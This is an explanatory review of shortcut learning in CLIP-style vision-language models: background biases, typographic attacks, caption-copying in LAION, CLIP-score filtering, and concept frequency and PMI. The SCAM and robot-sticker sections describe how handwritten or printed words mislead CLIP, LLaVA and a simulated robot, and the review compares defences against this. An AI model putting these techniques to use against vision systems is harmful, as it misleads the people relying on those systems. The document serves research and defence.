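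The pairs are also useful because one bird's easy background is the other's hard one. The table shows the zero-shot accuracies that Wang and colleagues report for OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

| Bird | On grass | On the other background |
|---|---|---|
| Brambling | 85.5% | 58.6% (sky) |
| Bulbul | 12.4% | 18.9% (sky) |
| Prairie chicken | 60.6% | 32.2% (snow) |
| Ptarmigan | 53.3% | 89.5% (snow) |

CLIP is less accurate on prairie chickens when they are on snow rather than grass, but more accurate on ptarmigans. This would happen if CLIP associated snow with ptarmigans and grass with prairie chickens. If photographs on snow were simply harder, accuracy would fall for both birds. The bramblings and bulbuls show the same pattern, although the bulbul's difference is small enough to be chance. This reversal is better evidence of a shortcut than a drop for one species, but it isn't conclusive, because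 ptarmigans on snow are usually white and their plumage might explain the difference.

Swapping the backgrounds would. Researchers could cut out the animals from both groups and paste them onto both kinds of background, so that all four combinations had the same artificial edges. If $a(f, b)$ is the accuracy with animals from group $f$ on backgrounds from group $b$, where E is easy and H is hard, the background's contribution to the drop is

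$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(E,E) - a(E,H) + a(H,E) - a(H,H)\big]$$

The rest of the difference between $a(E,E)$ and $a(H,H)$ comes from the animals. For ptarmigans, this would separate the effect of the snow from the effect of the white feathers.

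## Why does CLIP classify images by the words written in them?

CLIP classifies images by the words written in them because web captions often repeat those words. A model can do well in training by matching the writing in a picture to the caption, without recognising what else the picture shows. This typographic shortcut is the clearest example of one learned from web captions. Waterbirds and CelebA can't detect it because their groups differ in background or gender, but not in the writing in the pictures. A model that called any bird a waterbird when the word "waterbird" appeared beside it could still get a perfect score on Waterbirds.

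Goh and colleagues demonstrated the shortcut in 2021 by attaching a handwritten label to an object. CLIP classified the object as whatever was written on the label (recounted in Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026, *Not What You Asked For*).

### How often a written word changes the answer

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 99 models, mostly CLIP models and close relatives. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The researchers made a control version of each photograph by painting over the word in the colour of the note. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the written word. The comparison is much cleaner than CounterAnimal's because the two versions differ only in the writing, while CounterAnimal's easy and hard photographs show different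 animals.

The handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Replacing the handwriting with a computer font increased the drop to 36 points.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy without the word | Accuracy with the word | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI's | 97.8% | 36.6% | 61.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 96.5% | 60.8% | 35.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 97.6% | 39.7% | 57.9 |
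| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.1% | 40.1% | 59.0 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 98.5% | 74.7% | 23.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 29.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 36.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | Small unfiltered web sample | 74.7% | 74.3% | 0.4 |

The word misled OpenAI's ViT-L/14 in about 60% of the photographs. It had almost no effect on the model in the last row, probably because that model had too little training to learn to read. The full list contains 13 such lightly trained models, and their accuracy rose by 0.7 points on average when the word was visible. The other models' accuracy fell by about 30 points on average. A small drop is therefore evidence that a model resists written words only if the model can read them.

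The word misled ViT-B/16 more often than ViT-B/32, possibly because ViT-B/16 divides an image into smaller patches, which make letters easier to distinguish. The two-way choice also matters, because the written word is always one of the two answers. A note that says "taxi" would do less harm in a task with no "taxi" class.

Language models that accept images can inherit the problem. LLaVA uses an image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, and three of its smaller versions lost 39 to 59 points. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, lost less than 3. The results changed little when the question included a warning about misleading text.

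### Captions that copy the writing

A word in the image can be more useful in CLIP's training than the object. If 1 in 1,000 captions mentions a clock, a batch of 32,768 pairs contains about 33 such captions. A model that recognises the clock but nothing else can at best spread its probability evenly over those 33, which gives a loss of $\log 33$, or about 3.5. If the clock has "Be Mine" printed on its face and the caption is "Be Mine Wall Clock", a model that reads the two words can pick out the right caption almost with certainty, even without recognising the clock, so its loss is close to zero.

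Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often this happens in LAION-2B. They ran a text-spotting program on 1.99 billion images and compared the words it found with the captions. For each pair they computed

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of caption words that also appear in the image}}{\text{number of words in the caption}}$$

counting each distinct word once.

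| Measure | All images | Images that contain text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 1,985 million | 1,084 million (54.6%) |
| Share with at least one caption word in the image | 33.4% | 61.2% |
| Average overlap, exact matches | 15.4% | 28.2% |
| Average overlap, near matches included | 30.5% | 55.8% |

The second row comes from the paper's raw counts. Lin and colleagues write in their introduction that over 90% of captions share a word with the image, but later put the figure at around 60% of the images that contain text. The counts support the lower figure. The true overlap probably lies between the exact and near matches, since exact matching misses words that the program misspells, while near matching can pair words that are merely similar.

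When an image shows any words from its caption, it shows an average of 46% of them. Many of these images show book covers, posters, advertisements or printed gifts. One caption reads "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug", and the first four words are printed on the mug.

To find out what CLIP learns from such captions, Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B. The table shows the zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 models, each trained on 12 million image-caption pairs.

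| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 36.0% |
| No text in any image | 40.9% |
| Text in every image | 12.9% |
| Text in every image, but no word of it in the caption | 34.9% |
| Text in every image, at least 30% of the caption's words in the image | 5.5% |
| Text in every image, all of the caption's words in the image | 1.7% |

Text in the training images did little harm unless the captions repeated it. Models trained on captions that repeated the text learned to match words well but hardly learned to recognise objects. This fits the idea that the models learn to read instead of learning to recognise objects, but the sets of training images also differ in other ways. Captions that consist entirely of words from the image tend to be short, and a book cover or a slide may not show any object that ImageNet tests. Object recognition would therefore probably suffer somewhat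 even if the model couldn't read.

### One model's bias in another model's data

LAION's image-caption pairs were filtered using scores from OpenAI's CLIP, so CLIP's typographic shortcut can carry over to models trained on LAION. If captions that repeat the writing in the image get higher scores, more of those pairs pass the filter, and they make up a larger share of LAION than of the web.

To test whether the writing raises the scores, Lin and colleagues erased it from LAION images and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. As a control, they erased areas shaped like the writing in another image. They then recomputed the scores with OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

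| Version of the image | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.336 |
| All text erased | 0.297 |
| Random areas erased instead | 0.326 |
| Only the words shared with the caption erased | 0.299 |
| Random areas erased instead | 0.334 |

Allowing for the damage that erasing does, the shared words add about 0.035 to the score (0.334 minus 0.299). If $v$ is the score that a picture would get without those words and $r$ is what they add, the filter for English captions keeps a pair when

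$$v + r \geq 0.28$$

With $r = 0.035$, the rest of the picture only has to score 0.245 for the pair to pass the filter. The effect varies a lot between images, and some scored higher without the writing because it had nothing to do with the caption. The averages also come only from pairs that had already passed the filter, so we can't use them to work out how many passed because of their writing.

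A higher score didn't make a pair better training data. Lin and colleagues grouped pairs by how far the score fell when they erased all the text from the images, then trained a ResNet-50 on 3 million pairs from each group.

| Fall in score without the text | Mean CLIP score of the pairs | ImageNet accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (the score rose) | 0.319 | 18.1% |
| 0 or more | 0.339 | 12.6% |
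| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.9% |

The pairs that the filter rated highest produced the worst model. For comparison, 3 million random pairs gave 20.4%.

CC12M is a web dataset whose image-caption pairs were selected by fixed rules, without CLIP. Fewer of its images contain text than LAION's (37% against 55%), and the text overlaps less with the captions on average (6.2% against 15.4%). But the two datasets also differ in other ways, so the CLIP filter may not explain the whole gap.

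Westerhoff and colleagues make a more direct comparison, because they include models of the same design trained on differently filtered versions of CommonPool, a pool of web data. The table gives accuracy when the misleading word is visible.

| Filter applied to the pool | ViT-B/16, large pool | ViT-L/14, largest pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 74.7% |
| Captions that match ImageNet classes | 91.8% | – |
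| Images that resemble ImageNet's | 91.0% | – |
| LAION's procedure | 79.2% | 74.9% |
| Highest scores from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 | 71.2% | 57.6% |

Selecting training data by the scores of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy by about 17 points in both columns. All of these models got at least 97% right without the word, so the drop isn't due to trouble recognising the objects. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the filter seems to pass on that model's susceptibility to written words. The effect could also be less direct, if cleaner data helps a model learn everything faster, including how to read. However, LAION's own filtering procedure made no difference on the largest pool.

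The filter strengthens the shortcut but isn't needed to create it, since the ViT-L/14 trained on unfiltered data still lost 25 points. OpenAI's models came before LAION and show the strongest bias, so the bias has not simply grown from one generation to the next.

Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about those two generations. They rendered single words on blank backgrounds and measured each model's similarity score between the picture of a word and the word itself. The average was 0.368 for a model trained on LAION-2B and 0.317 for OpenAI's, so they considered the LAION model more biased toward text. But similarity scores from different models aren't on a common scale, and because the images contain no objects, the test measures how well a model reads. SCAM is the better guide for classification because it measures whether the word affects the model's answer more than the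 object does.

### Defences and what they cost

Lin and colleagues tried to remove the cause by dropping every LAION image in which their program found text. They then applied further quality filters and trained a new CLIP model on the remaining 107 million pairs. Its average similarity for rendered words fell to 0.163. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, but it was trained on about a quarter as much data, so removing the text may not explain the lower accuracy.

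More recent defences change a finished model. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the parts of CLIP's image encoder that handle writing. They trained simple classifiers on the output of each layer, and found that information about the object builds up gradually, while information about a written word appears abruptly in the second half of the network. They attribute this to a few attention heads, components that gather information from different patches of the image. To find them, they put text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and computed a score for each head $h$:

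$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_{t} A_{h,t}(x)}$$

Here $A_{h,t}(x)$ is the head's attention to patch $t$ of image $x$ when the head contributes to the embedding of the whole image. The fraction is the share of that attention on the text.

Hufe and colleagues went through the attention heads in order of score, starting with the highest, and switched off a head's contribution to the image embedding if doing so raised accuracy on images with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. In ViT-B/16, they switched off 8 of 144 heads. Across five models, the method raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, a collection of 1,000 images with misleading words.

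However, this also made the models much worse at reading. Their accuracy on a test of recognising words in pictures fell by 8 to 30 points. For ViT-B/16, it fell from 55.5% to 25.0% when the model chose from a short list of words.

A much simpler defence is to blur any text that a text detector finds in an image. This raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet pictures with misleading words from 51.9% to 75.1%, compared with 72.2% for Dyslexify, and hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary pictures. But the detector has to run on every new image, whereas Dyslexify changes the heads permanently and adds no computation.

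In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) find the heads in another way. They draw random directions in each head's output and calculate how strongly attention to the text pushes the output in those directions, compared with attention to the rest of the picture. They then stop heads with unusually high scores from passing information from the patches to the image embedding. The search needs 1,280 unlabelled images and takes less than a minute.

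Liu and colleagues compare their method with *Dyslexify* and with Defense-Prefix, a 2023 method that adds a learned token to the class names without changing the image encoder. The table shows averages over five models trained on LAION-2B. The middle column uses ImageNet photographs to which an image editor added a misleading word, for example on a billboard or neon sign.

| Defence | RTA-100 | ImageNet photographs with a misleading word | Ordinary ImageNet photographs |
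|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 71.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

Without a defence, the inserted word lowers accuracy by 24 points (81.5 minus 57.7). With the method of Liu and colleagues, it lowers accuracy by 4 points, and some of that drop may come from the editor altering the objects. The comparison is a little unfair to Dyslexify, which normally uses far more images to choose its heads and reached 68.5% on RTA-100 with its usual data. Liu and colleagues report how their method affects accuracy on ordinary pictures, but not how it affects reading, which is what Dyslexify harms most.

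### Watermarks in ImageNet

ImageNet models can also respond to writing, but for a different reason. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how VGG16, an older ImageNet network, uses the characters as evidence for "carton". *Mark My Words* (2023) found that the watermarks affect many other classes too, and that every network it studied was sensitive to them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced ImageNet-W, which tests for this sensitivity by adding a similar watermark to ImageNet's evaluation images.

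An ImageNet network only needs to detect what the watermark's characters look like, and it would lean toward "carton" whatever they meant. CLIP's typographic shortcut depends on the meaning, since "taxi" and "banana" change its answer in different ways. A model could therefore have either shortcut without the other.

CLIP may well share the watermark shortcut to some extent. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested both ImageNet models and large foundation models, and report that the watermark affects nearly every modern vision model. Product photographs with Chinese watermarks are common on the web, so CLIP could have learned to associate them with packaging. Hufe and colleagues found that the attention head with the highest text score in CLIP's ViT-B/16 responds to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet photographs. This shows that CLIP detects watermarks, but not that a watermark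 leads it to classify the image as a carton.

*SwordBench* uses the name ImageNet-W for a different test, which lays transparent English class names such as "church" over the pictures. Some of these words mislead classifiers built on CLIP, but they also mislead classifiers built on DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. The classifiers probably learn much of this shortcut from the benchmark's training pictures, which are watermarked with their own class names, so the results can't be taken as evidence about zero-shot CLIP.

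### When reading is the right thing to do

Reading the text in an image is often a legitimate way to identify what the image shows. A shop sign may be the only thing that distinguishes a pharmacy from the optician next door, and the title on a book's cover is part of the book's identity. Lin and colleagues give brand logos and slogans as examples of text that belongs to the content, unlike the name "EMILY" on a bag. Someone has to decide which text is a legitimate cue, just as someone has to decide whether a taxi's yellow color is one.

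CLIP's training doesn't distinguish between the objects in an image and the words written in it. If someone posts a photograph of a clock with a note that says "taxi", the caption may well mention the taxi, so the word is good evidence about the caption. It becomes a spurious feature only when the user wants to know what the object is, and the prompt "a photo of a taxi" doesn't make that clear enough. A fairer test might add a third option, such as "a clock next to a note that says taxi", to check whether CLIP can represent both facts at once.

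Lin and colleagues measured the trade-off with BLIP, a related model that can answer questions about pictures. After training on 3 million pairs without text in the images, it correctly answered 13.7% of questions that require reading and 71.2% of questions about ordinary photographs. When every training image contained text, the figures were 19.1% and 68.9%. When the training pairs were those most dominated by text, whose scores fell by at least 0.3 once the text was removed, both figures were lower, at 18.4% and 64.2%.

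How much a model should rely on written words depends on the task. A model that diagnoses skin lesions rarely needs them. Hufe and colleagues found that adding misleading words to the pictures lowered the accuracy of one such model, built on CLIP, from 77.8% to 55.2%. Switching off the text heads raised it to 70.9% and lowered accuracy on pictures without added words by only 0.3 points.

A household robot is a harder case. Iranmanesh and Liu simulated a robot that used CLIP to identify objects, and placed stickers around the home with the name of the object it was looking for. The stickers misled the robot in 40 of the 59 analysable trials, and it sometimes picked up and delivered the wrong object. Removing its ability to read would protect it from the stickers, but it might then be unable to tell a jar of salt from a jar of sugar.

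## Do concept frequency and co-occurrence in captions predict CLIP's errors?

Concept frequency and co-occurrence in captions both predict CLIP's average accuracy, but they are poor predictors of its answer for a single image. CLIP tends to be less accurate on concepts that its training captions rarely mention, and on common concepts shown with things that the captions rarely mention alongside them. Only errors of the second kind suggest a shortcut. CLIP may miss a night snake because it was trained on too few examples, but if it misses a polar bear on grass because nearly all its training examples showed polar bears with snow, it is relying on the snow. More photographs of night snakes should help CLIP recognise them, whereas more photographs of polar bears on snow could make it worse at recognising polar bears on grass.

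### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

An early large study of frequency came from Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They counted concepts as follows:

1. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly class names and nouns from captions.
2. They reduced the words in the training captions to their dictionary forms and found the captions that contained every word of a concept's name.
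3. They used RAM++, an image-tagging model, to find the training images that showed the concept.
4. They counted the image-caption pairs that matched on both sides.

For ten CLIP models trained on four web datasets, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of this count. The table shows four of the models, with concepts grouped by their count in each model's training data. CC3M contains 3 million captioned web images.

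| Model and training data | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CC3M | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16, CC12M | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 47.4% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

Concepts in the last column are about a thousand times as frequent as those in the second, and ViT-B/32's accuracy is 19 points higher on them, a gain of about 6 points for every tenfold increase in frequency. The trend persisted when Udandarao and colleagues removed the training images most similar to the test images, and when they used a dataset made entirely of synthetic images and captions.

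The low counts are unreliable. ViT-L/14 recognised concepts with a count of zero slightly more often than those with counts of 1 to 10, so many of the zero-count concepts were probably in the data. The researchers set a strict threshold for the tagger because they preferred to miss some images rather than count wrong ones.

Rare concepts also tend to be hard to classify for reasons other than rarity. Udandarao and colleagues collected new photographs of 290 rare concepts, and CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on them than on ImageNet. The concepts include many birds, such as the Kentucky warbler and Cassin's finch. These names are rare because they refer to narrow categories, which have many lookalikes. A model trained on equal numbers of images of every species might still often misclassify them.

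### Rare things and rare names

In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) included synonyms when they counted how often each concept appears in LAION's captions, because a familiar thing can have an unfamiliar name. They asked ChatGPT for other names for each concept and searched the captions for all of them. They then used Llama 2 to discard captions that used the word in another sense, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger".

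They also replaced each class name in the prompts with its most frequent synonym. "Cash machine" became "ATM", which is ten times as common in LAION. The images and the model stayed the same, so any improvement came from the words. For a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.6% on a flower dataset. It rose only from 62.9% to 63.6% on ImageNet and from 63.8% to 64.0% on CUB, the source of the birds in Waterbirds.

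So better names hardly help with individual bird species, perhaps because most of them have only one common name. Parashar and colleagues got better results by retrieving up to 500 LAION images per species, training a simple classifier on the image embeddings, and combining that classifier with the prompts.

| Method | The more frequent 80% of CUB species | The rarest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Original names | 69.1% | 40.1% |
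| Most frequent synonyms | 69.3% | 40.6% |
| Synonyms and retrieved images | 79.3% | 50.4% |

The retrieved images raised both figures by about 10 points and left the 29-point gap between them almost unchanged. Either the image encoder had learned too little about rare birds for extra examples to close the gap, or rare birds are harder to tell apart.

### Has the frequency result held up?

Concept frequency has predicted CLIP's errors, but with exceptions that matter for individual classes. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that CLIP's accuracy on a class depends less on the class's frequency than an ordinary classifier's does. They attribute this to each batch of captions mentioning only some of the possible classes, so a rare class doesn't have to compete with all the common ones at every step. When they trained an ordinary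 classifier with a random subset of classes at each step, its bias toward common classes shrank.

They also found that, in a dataset of 15 million Flickr images, 29 of ImageNet's classes appeared in fewer than ten captions, yet a CLIP model trained on that data recognised 12 of those classes at least half the time. It was right on 48% of pictures of the kuvasz, a dog breed for which they found no captions, though their search may have missed some. The link between frequency and accuracy weakened as training sets grew, but it weakened less for specialised collections such as CUB, which contains bird images, so frequency still matters for birds.

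These studies compare classes that differ in many ways besides frequency. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) tests the effect of frequency more directly by changing how often rare concepts from LAION-400M appear in training. A model trained on rare concepts more often did better on rare ImageNet classes than a comparison model trained on twice as many examples, with almost no loss of accuracy on common classes. This is good evidence that frequency affects accuracy, but it can't fully explain it, because some very frequent classes still had low accuracy.

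*Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) reports that CLIP does badly on fungi and plant diseases, whose names are mostly rare words. With a few labelled examples, using only the image encoder could work better than using both encoders, so the text encoder seems to be the weaker of the two for these classes.

### Measuring co-occurrence

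The usual measure of co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information (PMI). For two concepts $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of captions that mention $a$ and $p(a,b)$ is the share that mention both. If the two were unrelated, the fraction would be 1 and its logarithm 0.

Suppose a million captions include 1,000 that mention polar bears, 10,000 that mention snow and 400 that mention both. By chance, we would expect 10 captions to mention both (1,000 × 10,000 / 1,000,000). The pair is therefore 40 times as common as expected by chance, and the PMI is $\log 40$, or about 3.7. Doubling the number of polar bear captions, both with and without snow, would leave the PMI the same, so PMI is useful for separating co-occurrence from frequency.

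A high PMI isn't enough to create a shortcut. As with CounterAnimal's backgrounds, snow must favour "polar bear" over its rivals. Since $\text{PMI}(a,b)$ equals $\log [p(b \mid a)/p(b)]$, subtracting the value for a rival class $a'$ gives

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) - \text{PMI}(a',b) = \log \frac{p(b \mid a)}{p(b \mid a')}$$

If 2% of captions about brown bears mention snow and 40% of captions about polar bears do, a mention of snow raises the odds of "polar bear" over "brown bear" by a factor of 20.

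### Testing CLIP on unusual pairs

*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) computed PMI for pairs of words in LAION-400M's captions. It included only the 21,718 words that occurred more than 10,000 times, so none was truly rare. Each test image showed an object from an ImageNet class together with something else, and CLIP had to identify the class.

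In the first experiment, a language model wrote a caption for each of 200,000 pairs, and the image generator Flux.1-dev turned the captions into pictures. One picture shows a blueberry muffin balanced on a rifle. The second experiment used real ImageNet photographs, each with a small generated object pasted in that covered at most a tenth of the picture. A further test used LLaVA, with image encoders from two CLIP models, on two sets of questions about pictures. The PMI for each question was the average over all pairs of words in the question and its correct answer.

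The accuracy gap in the table is accuracy on the 5% of examples with the highest PMI minus accuracy on the 5% with the lowest.

| Test | Model | Correlation with PMI | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.97 | 14 points |
| Photographs with a pasted object | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.75 | 10 points |
| Questions that require reading | LLaVA with LAION's CLIP | 0.70 | 15 points |
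| Open-ended questions | LLaVA with LAION's CLIP | 0.62 | 15 points |
| Yes-or-no questions | LLaVA with LAION's CLIP | 0.80 | 4 points |
| Questions that require reading | LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP | 0.76 | 10 points |
| Open-ended questions | LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP | 0.73 | 13 points |

The accuracy gap is a better guide to the size of the effect than the correlations, which make it look stronger than it is. CLIP's answer for a single image is either right or wrong, so a correlation of 0.97 must describe averages over many images with similar PMI. If PMI were normally distributed and accuracy rose steadily with it, a 14-point gap would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.07 for individual images.

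Flux.1-dev, which made the generated images, also learned from existing images, so it may draw objects less well in unusual combinations. CLIP's accuracy would then fall because the muffin was badly drawn, not because it was on a rifle. Qu and Xie found the pictures realistic, but a fairer check would be to ask people to name the objects. The pasted images avoid most of this problem because the object CLIP has to name comes from a real photograph and only the addition is generated. The 10-point gap is therefore the most convincing result for CLIP.

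PMI also measures how words co-occur in captions, which may have nothing to do with what the images show. One of Qu and Xie's high-PMI images shows a chicken pot pie on a colourful chart. They looked up each ImageNet class by the last word of its name, so "pot pie" became "pie", and the high PMI probably comes from captions about pie charts. Errors like this should weaken the measured relationship, so the true effect of visual co-occurrence could be larger.

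The published PMI values are all about 19 too low, because the formulas divide by the number of distinct words and word pairs instead of the number of captions. A negative PMI normally means that two words appear together less often than expected by chance. After correction, however, "banana" and "breakfast" (published as −17.9) appear together roughly three times as often as expected by chance, and "muffin" and "rifle" (−23.0) about one-fiftieth as often. The shift is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect the correlations.

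The results for LLaVA are harder to attribute to CLIP. Questions with a high PMI often have answers that a language model could guess without the picture, such as the colour of a banana. Words that go together in LAION's captions mostly go together in other text too, so LLaVA's language model could have learned the same associations from that text. LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the words in a question had a higher PMI, but Qu and Xie report this only for questions whose correct answer was "yes". Showing a bias would also require the rate of false "yes" answers, which Hosseini and colleagues use in their hallucination gap.

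Qu and Xie also trained CLIP further on photographs with pasted objects. The accuracy gap on new pasted images fell from 10 points to 1, but the correlation on the generated images hardly changed. CLIP may have learned to ignore pasted objects without getting better at handling unusual combinations.

### Evidence that CLIP can combine familiar objects

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They took captioned photographs whose objects had each appeared in CLIP's training data, but never all together. CLIP found the right photograph for a caption about as often as it did for familiar combinations. Its success depended on how common the individual objects were, measured by the geometric mean of their frequencies:

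$$f_{\text{avg}} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} f(o_i) \right)^{1/n}$$

Here $f(o_i)$ is the number of training examples that contain object $o_i$. For two objects with 100 and 10,000 examples, the geometric mean is 1,000.

This result is compatible with Qu and Xie's because the tasks differ. The retrieval test counts only objects that the caption names. If the caption mentions a muffin and a rifle, both objects help CLIP find the picture. Qu and Xie's prompts name only the muffin, so the rifle can only distract CLIP. Waterbirds and CounterAnimal resemble Qu and Xie's task because their usual prompts name the animal but not the background. CLIP could recognise both a gull and a forest and still pick the wrong class when it has to ignore the forest.

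The retrieval test was also fairly lenient. CLIP succeeded if the right photograph was among its first ten choices, and a new combination of three objects could include pairs CLIP had often seen. Wiedemer and colleagues expect their result to extend to objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, but they didn't test this.

### Could "landbird" simply be too rare?

No one seems to have published a count of "waterbird" or "landbird" in LAION's captions, even though papers still use these words in prompts. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, for example, uses "A photo of a landbird in forest". Counting them would take little storage or time. Parashar and colleagues stored the text of LAION-400M in about 60 gigabytes and searched LAION-2B for all 1,000 ImageNet concepts in five hours.

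A rare name could well explain part of a low score. As described earlier, ViT-L/14 did far better on Waterbirds with species names than with class names. But more familiar names may not explain all of that improvement, because the change also removed "water" and "land" from most of the prompts.

Rarity alone should make CLIP worse at recognising a class on any background, so it doesn't explain why waterbirds are harder to recognise on land than on water. Ranasinghe and colleagues found an 18-point difference between these groups for OpenAI's CLIP, even though they represented each class by its species names. The frequency of a species can't explain this difference either, because the test backgrounds in Waterbirds were assigned at random.

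Dai and Joshi (2024) test this more directly in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*. They kept the prompts "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird" unchanged and erased the backgrounds from the images. In all three CLIP models they tested, accuracy rose for waterbirds that had been on land and fell for those that had been on water. A rare class name or a badly placed threshold would be the same before and after the backgrounds were erased, so neither alone would explain these changes. Erasing the backgrounds could also have shifted all the scores, but that would have changed accuracy in the same direction for both groups of waterbirds.

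However, a rare name might make the shortcut worse. CLIP's text encoder splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces. If too few training captions contained "landbird" for CLIP to learn what it means, the word's embedding may depend mostly on "land" and "bird". The difference between the two prompt embeddings, $t_w - t_l$, would then be close to the difference between the embeddings of "water" and "land", and CLIP would be classifying the background. Researchers could check this by computing the cosine similarity between these two differences, then repeating the calculation with species names in the prompts.

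CelebA's class names are less likely to be too rare, since "blond" and "hair" are ordinary words. But the spelling might matter, because many writers use "blonde" for women and "blond" for men. Adding an "e" to the prompt could change how strongly CLIP associates it with gender.

### Why captions undercount backgrounds

People rarely describe what they expect the reader to assume. Someone at a stadium, for example, is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to describe the crowd and the field. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) call this reporting bias in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, and connect it with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, one of which is to give no more information than the occasion requires.

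Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B for words about position, number, negation and time, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described something visible. Phrases such as "left of" and "under" described a visible arrangement in only about 0.1% of captions, while the word "black" appeared in 3.2%. They didn't count mentions of backgrounds, but the same reasoning applies. Most people expect a gull to be near the sea, so few captions mention the sea, but they are more likely to mention a rooftop when the gull is on one.

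This can distort PMI badly. Return to the million captions, but suppose now that 900 of the 1,000 polar bears stand on snow and that 20,000 of the million images show snow. In the images, the pair is 45 times as common as chance. If 10,000 captions mention snow but only 50 of them are about polar bears, the pair is just 5 times as common as chance in the captions. In general,

$$\text{ratio in captions} = \text{ratio in images} \times \frac{m_a}{m}$$

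where $m$ is the share of all snowy images whose captions mention the snow, and $m_a$ is the same share for snowy images of polar bears. Here $m$ is 50% and $m_a$ is about 6%. If people mentioned snow equally often whatever else was in the picture, the two shares would cancel out. The error arises because they mention it less often when it is typical, which is also when it is most useful as a shortcut.

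CLIP can still learn to associate snow with "polar bear" when no caption mentions the snow, because it is trained on the whole image. Dai and Joshi found signs of such associations when they compared the prompts "a photo of a camel" and "a photo of a cow" with hundreds of pictures of deserts and pastures that contained neither animal. The camel prompt was closer to the deserts and the cow prompt to the pastures. Prompts for polar bears and pandas showed the same pattern with glaciers and bamboo forests.

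Such associations can be useful in ordinary photographs. *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* (2023) reports that adding a bird's habitat to the prompts raised CLIP's accuracy on CUB and another bird dataset. The same prompts would probably lower accuracy on Waterbirds, where half of the test birds are on the wrong background.

A better measure for shortcuts would combine the words in the caption with the background in the image:

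$$\log \frac{p(\text{caption mentions } a,\ \text{image shows } b)}{p(\text{caption mentions } a)\; p(\text{image shows } b)}$$

Udandarao and colleagues have already published much of what this requires. They searched the captions and the images separately for concepts that include scenes as well as animals. The image tagger could introduce errors if it tends to label polar bear images with "snow" even when they contain none, so someone would need to check a sample of its labels by hand.

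## Do larger models or more data remove web-learned shortcuts?

Neither larger models nor more data removes these shortcuts. Larger CLIP models make fewer mistakes when an animal appears on an unusual background, but mostly because they recognise animals better on every background. More training data helps up to about a billion image-caption pairs, but helps little beyond that. Models trained on carefully selected data do better on some tests, but they were also trained differently in other ways, so the data may not explain the improvement.

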